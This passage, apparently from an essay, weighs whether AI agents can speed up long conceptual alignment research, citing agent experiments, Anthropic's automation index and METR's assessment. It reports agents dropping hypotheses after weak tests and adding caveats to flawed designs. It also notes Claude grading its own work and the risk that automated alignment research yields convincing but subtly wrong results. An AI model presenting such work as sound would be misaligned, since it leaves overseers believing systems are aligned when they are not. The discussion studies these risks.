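Kirgis and colleagues studied open-ended research directly. They took the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

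The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found their first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents gave up those hypotheses after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

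If Soares is right, conceptual research is slow because people have to notice that a framework is subtly wrong and find a better one. These agents were bad at that. They might speed up the routine parts of the 12-year chain, but a person would still have to decide when to abandon an approach. The evidence is limited, since it comes from two papers and the reviewers knew AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent.

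A larger study found a similar weakness. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 AI agents that each led a study over 12 weeks, with people choosing only the broad themes. The agents' studies scored higher for rigour than recent human papers but lower for novelty, and 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers. This result is more favourable to the 2025 post's argument than the one from Chen and colleagues. If AI systems can carry out research but rarely come up with new concepts, an unfinished human theory could provide those concepts.

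People would still have to judge whether the AI systems had finished the research correctly. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leading people to believe wrongly that they had aligned the next system. If researchers expect to hand a project over, a reliable way to check the answer may be more useful than another year of progress towards it. A commenter on the 2025 post similarly suggested prioritising ways to verify an approach and evidence about whether it will ultimately work.

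AI companies' own figures show rapid automation, but they mostly concern research in general. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It also describes an experiment on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two people closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. A group of AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends, which agrees with what Kirgis and colleagues found.

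In September, Anthropic followed this with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For its automation index, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude rate how much of the work AI did. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. One problem with the index is that Claude graded itself. Another is that even if Claude leads a high share of tasks, people could still be making the few judgements on which a long project depends.

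Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

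METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

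The twofold figure is for AI capabilities, so it brings the deadline closer but doesn't necessarily speed up the chain. Suppose the chain needs eight more years, and the deadline was also eight years away at the old pace of AI progress. At twice that pace, the deadline is four years away. If a quarter of each remaining step is experiments that can't be sped up, those take two years, and AI systems would have to do the other six years of work in two, or three times as fast. None of these studies measured a speed-up like that for long conceptual research.
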